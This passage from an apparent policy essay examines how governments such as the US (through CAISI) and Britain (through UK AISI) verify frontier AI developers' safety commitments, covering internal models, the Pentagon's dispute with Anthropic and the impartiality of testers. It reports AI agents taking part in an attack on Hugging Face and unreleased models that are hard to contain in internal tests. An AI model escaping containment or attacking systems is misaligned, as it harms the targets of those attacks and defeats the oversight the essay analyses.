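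These problems affect a developer's own testers too. In a late November letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, UK AISI wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that it saw "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government with complete access might still have to conclude that nobody can tell whether a model is safe enough. That finding would be useful because, under the Seoul commitments, a company may proceed only if it assesses that the risks would stay below its thresholds.

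### Models that stay inside the company

Most government checks come shortly before a release. Under the June order, a developer that doesn't share a model with any outside partner never has to start the 30-day period. The laws in California and the EU also focus on models that reach the market. California does require summaries of internal risks, but the companies write these themselves.

This matters because the best models may not reach the public soon after training. According to Mills, OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates spoke to her, and they described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies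 to stop training new models altogether.

The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But there is public evidence of the gap in ability. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

An OpenAI spokesperson responded by pointing to new safety requirements that could slow the company's releases. Those requirements deal with public releases, but Mills's sources were also worried about what happens before release. On internal use, Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company accepted responsibility for how it trains and uses its models, and said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It had already delayed an early stage of training for one recent model to improve security. Neither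 spokesperson disputed that the stronger models exist.

An internal model can do damage without being released. Most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed only days later that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). A scheme for testing models before release might not have covered that research model.

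Companies may also protect internal models less than public ones. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written research with senior staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". A company can have a reason to leave safeguards out, since a researcher studying hacking needs a model that doesn't refuse to help. But that model also has fewer restraints if it goes wrong or an intruder gains access to it.

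Developers also use their models to build the next ones. UK AISI told Burnham that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". If that happens inside a company, a government that waits for a release before examining a model may start several generations too late.

Stricter checks on releases could make this worse. A developer that faces a long test before selling a model, but none before using it internally, has a reason to keep the model and sell its output, such as mathematical proofs or finished software. Mills reported that some people already favour keeping the most capable models inside the companies and letting outsiders benefit through products. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards have to cover risky internal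 uses as well as public releases.

A check on internal models needs a trigger other than a release date. A government could require developers to notify it when they begin a training run above a certain size, when a model crosses a threshold in internal tests, or when staff first let a model act on the company's own systems without supervision. A notice after training starts would come early enough to affect what the company does next. Officials would still need access to logs to find out whether a company had failed to send a notice.

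### What would improve the view

The proposal that has moved furthest in Congress, Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI into law and give it a little more money. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. At present an administration could close or reshape CAISI without asking Congress. Transformer expects legal status to offer some protection from that and to help with recruitment.

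The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would have to vote separately to provide the money. With the full amount, CAISI would have about a third more than it has now, and roughly a quarter of what UK AISI had before its latest increase. Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient". According to Roll Call, he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to lift a cap on how many technical experts CAISI may hire, then withdrew both. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

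With $100 million, CAISI could test more models, repeat old tests and compete better for staff. It would still have no right to see anything, because the bill would not oblige developers to submit their models. The bill does call for a study of whether CAISI should have more powers and whether it should move out of its parent institute. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected the smaller sum to let the centre do what it does now "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

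Some officials would rather have the National Security Agency do the testing, according to Gold. The NSA would bring secret knowledge of hacking. Others in the administration consider CAISI the only agency with the right staff, and worry that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would get in the way. Moving the testing would not by itself give the government access to models that companies choose not to share.

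The FRONTIER Act would go much further for the largest developers, because its licensed verifiers could demand records, interviews and access to systems. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes putting examiners inside the companies, as federal inspectors work inside nuclear plants and large banks. Within six months, federal agencies would publish hazard levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Examiners would then check those safeguards. They could follow an internal model from the start of training, which pre-release tests do not allow.

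Nuclear inspection also gives a rough idea of how many staff this would take. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two resident inspectors at an operating plant, and limits how long they stay so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. Two examiners at each of the six companies in the White House accord would be 12 people, two-fifths of CAISI's current staff. Two would probably be too few for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once, so AI tools would do most of the reading, and the examiners would have to check those tools.

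Britain has given UK AISI money but no powers. In October 2025, a minister was asked whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions and replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That approach suits a hospital's diagnostic software better than a model that its developer never releases. Burnham has since included independent verification of AI development in his principles for an agreement between the G20 countries, whose summit Britain will host in November 2027. He conceded that the world could not wait until then to act.

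## Can a home government be an impartial verifier?

More staff and better access would help a government learn what a model can do, but they would not stop officials from being lenient with a national champion or punishing a company whose chief executive has displeased the president. The Seoul text names home governments as its only example of a trusted actor but does not explain why they should be trusted.

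An impartial verifier has nothing to gain from either a pass or a fail. No politician can tell it what to conclude or when to keep quiet. It holds every company to the same standard, and it publishes enough about its methods and findings for others to check them. Few public bodies meet all these conditions, but people can accept an imperfect verifier if they can get a second opinion.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is an example of a home regulator that fell short. It certified Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. When a second MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the plane the next day, the European Union a day later, and the FAA a day after that. The FAA said it had been waiting for evidence linking the two crashes, which may be true, but other countries became less willing to take its word. Europe's regulator insisted on reviewing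 the redesigned plane itself before letting it fly again.

### Who directs CAISI?

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose head the president can fire at will, so it was never independent in the way a court is. In 2026 the White House took much closer control of it.

The first sign was the removal of Collin Burns as director in April, after four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the Commerce Department's milder account, that it had picked Burns but chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still joining. An official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Fall was a plausible choice because he had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The department could also reasonably have argued that rival companies might doubt that someone fresh from Anthropic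 would judge that company fairly, but its statement didn't.

On 5 May, CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, then deleted the notice within days. Gold's sources said the White House had asked for the deletion because the notice would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. CAISI was also told to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

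CAISI then stopped publishing its reports in June. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who works in the White House, was one of the officials who ordered the halt, according to Gizmodo. A White House spokeswoman described the administration's AI work as "a whole-of-government effort." The pause was supposed to last while officials implemented the June executive order. They finished the order's testing framework by early August, but CAISI had still not resumed its reports in November, ABC News reported. Members of Congress had begun asking why in August.

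By then Fall had resigned too. In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised the story, which also disclosed that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. On 8 November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices.

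The administration justified the October plan by saying that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. This is believable, because CAISI had tested models in the spring and summer while other people decided what to do about them, and testing isn't much use if nobody consults the testers. Some people also think that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and money.

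Britain offers some support for that view. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer found that the institute has more influence across its government than CAISI has in Washington. But UK AISI has kept publishing its findings. A member of its staff can advise the prime minister without much harm to the institute's credibility as long as outsiders can compare the advice with the test results.

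Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has publicly shown that an official changed a result, but the pause did keep findings about American models from the public, whatever the motive. The only joint result that CAISI and UK AISI published in July found that a Chinese model trailed the American ones. That result may well be right, but a government can mislead people by publishing only flattering comparisons, even if it doesn't falsify any tests.

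### Promoter and customer

The Commerce Department exists to help American business. Transformer quotes its mission as to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities", and some members of Congress worry that this could conflict with CAISI's work on safety. When Lutnick renamed the centre in 2025, he complained about regulation imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. An agency can evaluate a product while also wanting it to sell, but it will then be less willing to welcome a bad result.

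Congress has dealt with this conflict of interest before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory role to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The government also buys AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million and made similar deals with Google, OpenAI and xAI. A large customer has a good reason to test carefully, because it suffers if the product fails. But it may also want fewer restrictions than the developer thinks safe, as the Pentagon did in a dispute with Anthropic that went to court.

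### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

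Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The supply-chain label is meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, so it is hard to see how it could fit a company so essential that the military must force it to sell.

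Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designations followed on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before approving it. By the end of the case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody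 can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied the company a fair hearing. She also found that the designation was arbitrary and outside the statute. An email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, is especially damaging to the claim of a security threat. Michael wrote about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

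The Pentagon won the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the broader law behind it, passed in 2018, doesn't require a bad motive, and that a company that shapes its model's behavior, and could make it refuse certain tasks, can be a risk even if its intentions are good. Anthropic has no remote switch, but it trains each new version, and the judges reasoned that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. They also thought Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its views on regulation.

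Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Pentagon along similar lines, arguing that the military needs to know a tool will work and that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses makes that uncertain. This is a sound argument for buying from someone else, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. But it doesn't justify calling a supplier a security risk when the Pentagon could end the contract instead. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

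Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

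The decision was not based on any test of Claude. Even the majority in Washington relied on what any developer, including OpenAI or Google, could do to its next model. The National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, in April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court.

The dispute was about how a customer may use a model, while the Seoul commitments are about when a model is too dangerous to build or release. But a developer that saw this happen may hesitate to make any safety promise that its home government could find inconvenient. Michael, who was involved in the dispute, is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which monitors whether Anthropic and five competitors are keeping to the White House accord. He may do that job fairly, but his part in the dispute would disqualify him from judging a court case about Anthropic.

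### Taking Mythos and Fable offline

The export controls of June 2026 had a better technical basis. In April, Anthropic had itself judged Mythos too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding security flaws. In June it released Fable, a public version with extra safeguards. Days later, Lutnick signed a letter imposing controls on both models. According to Gold, officials worried that users could get around the safeguards.

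Some of that worry came from Amazon, which took concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and hosts its models, so it was well placed to notice a problem and had reasons not to exaggerate it, but it also sells its own models. An impartial verifier can accept a tip from an interested party, but should then run its own tests and act on the results.

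CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the letter, and Fall received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a "war of influence" among people with access to the president, in which CAISI's evaluations mattered little. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic restore access. By then, Cairncross and Bessent disagreed about who should lead on AI.

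Anthropic called the government's actions overblown and not grounded in technical facts, according to Gold. Outsiders can't settle the argument, because the government published neither its test results nor the standard the models failed. A way around the safeguards can't have been enough to fail a model, because UK AISI had found one for every system it tested in 2025, and those systems stayed on sale.

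The June executive order had just stated that it did not create a mandatory licence for new models, but Axios judged that Lutnick's letter in effect created a licensing regime that could later extend to other developers.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

At about the same time, the White House also pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, then its strongest model, to government-approved partners. Gold reported that OpenAI objected to this approach as unsustainable. The government later cleared the model for wide release. Transformer found that CAISI was again only peripherally involved, and officials published no test to explain the delay or the approval.

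The government gave Anthropic a binding order and OpenAI a request. There may be an innocent reason for the difference. Fable was already public and GPT-5.6 was not, so a request could still achieve something. But Anthropic is in court against the government and OpenAI supplies the Pentagon, so people will suspect favouritism, and the government has no good way to answer them without publishing its findings.

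The officials' caution looked wiser after July, when copies of GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. But the attack doesn't show that officials had foreseen the danger, and limiting who could buy the model would not have stopped a test inside OpenAI.

### Which government counts?

In September 2026 the American government also limited what another country's testers could see. Cairncross's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their new models until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the official reason was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners. "Because they're American companies," a senior official told Politico, adding that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

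A home government has a case for testing a model before other governments do. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them, and a government's first duty is to protect its own hospitals and power stations. But British hospitals face the same risk, and American officials could have tested the models alongside UK AISI.

Kelly pointed out that Claude Opus 5.5 was the second model Anthropic had withheld from the institute in a month, after Mythos 5.1. Britain regained access by 11 October after its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied behind the scenes (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The Straits Times reported that the White House and the two companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the change. A government that gets access through quiet lobbying may need the favour again, which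 gives it a reason to soften its findings.

Google DeepMind complicates the idea of a home government further. It has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is in California. The Seoul text determines the home government by where the signing company has its headquarters, and Google signed, so DeepMind's home government is the United States. The reports of the September request named only OpenAI and Anthropic, but Butcher, citing The Telegraph, lists DeepMind among the developers whose unreleased models UK AISI can test again. If that is right, US officials had been deciding whether a British agency could test models from a laboratory in London.

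Other signatories have home governments with even closer ties to them:

| Developer | Home government | That government's interest in the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | United States | Buys AI from several of them and wants them to beat Chinese rivals |
| Mistral AI | France | The state investment bank owns shares |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | The country's national security adviser chairs the company |
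| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi |
| Zhipu.ai | China | Funds owned by local governments have invested |

When the Technology Innovation Institute consults its home government about a threshold, it is consulting its owner. State ownership did not make the institute keep its promises, since it had published no safety framework by December 2025.

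Since 2023, China's government has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering chatbots and similar products to the Chinese public, and the American testers have no such power. But the assessors look closely for content that the Communist Party forbids, and a foreign government would learn little from a pass about whether a model can help somebody build a weapon. The United States put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025, so neither government is likely to trust the other's findings about the company. UK AISI could still test Zhipu's GLM-5.2 without asking Beijing, because anyone can download its weights.

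A foreign verifier isn't automatically impartial. The European Commission has no domestic interest in protecting American companies, but the US government can accuse it of holding them back to help European ones. In 2023, France argued against binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models while Mistral, a French developer, was lobbying against them too.

### Protecting the testers from pressure

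The bill to write CAISI into law would give it some protection, but legal status alone would not have prevented most of what happened in 2026. Lutnick could still have invited the White House to help run CAISI, and Cairncross could still have asked it to stop publishing. A stronger statute would forbid anyone outside the agency from changing or withholding a finding, and require its director to tell Congress if anyone tried.

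Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to another department, such as Energy, State or the Pentagon. Each would bring useful expertise, but the Pentagon would be a poor choice while it is fighting one of the main developers in court.

A fixed term would make dismissing a director after four days more conspicuous, but it might not prevent the dismissal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five members serve five-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. But Trump removed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, years before his term ended. That same year, the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of two other independent boards while their lawsuits continued.

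Publishing the test methods would do more to keep a tester impartial, because the methods don't depend on who holds the job. ABC News compares CAISI with the American road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. An AI tester could publish its pass marks before a test and its results soon after a model's release. It could keep the hacking tasks secret from the public but show them to a congressional committee. If this had been the practice in June 2026, people could have compared Fable and GPT-5.6 with the same standard. If reports were due on a fixed schedule, everybody would also notice when one was missing.

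Joint testing by CAISI and UK AISI, which have worked together this way before, would provide the second opinion. If both received each model at the same time, neither could hide a bad result without the other knowing. The September request shows how easily a home government can interrupt such an arrangement. Developers could promise simultaneous access in their contracts with both institutes, but an export control would override those contracts. Tests that depend on nuclear secrets would still have to stay national.

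### Is a partial check better than none?

Everyone else who might verify a developer's promises has a stake too. A hired auditor wants to keep its client. A licensed verifier would need the government that removed Burns to renew its licence. Companies have the most to gain from a favourable finding. Ruling out governments for partiality would leave the job to parties with conflicts at least as serious.

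A known bias can also make some findings more convincing. If a US government that badly wants American companies to beat China reports that one of their models is dangerous, it is probably not exaggerating. If the government is in conflict with a company, a favorable finding about that company would be more convincing than an unfavorable one.

Government testers also do useful work regardless of politics. CAISI found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, under the same president, and OpenAI's users were safer within a day. That benefit didn't depend on anyone outside the company trusting CAISI.

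An official's announcement that the government has tested a model may falsely reassure people, and the developer may cite the test if something goes wrong. If officials can cancel tests or use them to target a company they disfavour, developers may also be less willing to show testers their problems. Both risks are smaller when the findings are public. Unpublished findings can still lead a company to fix a flaw, but the public cannot tell whether the model passed or officials chose to ignore a failure.
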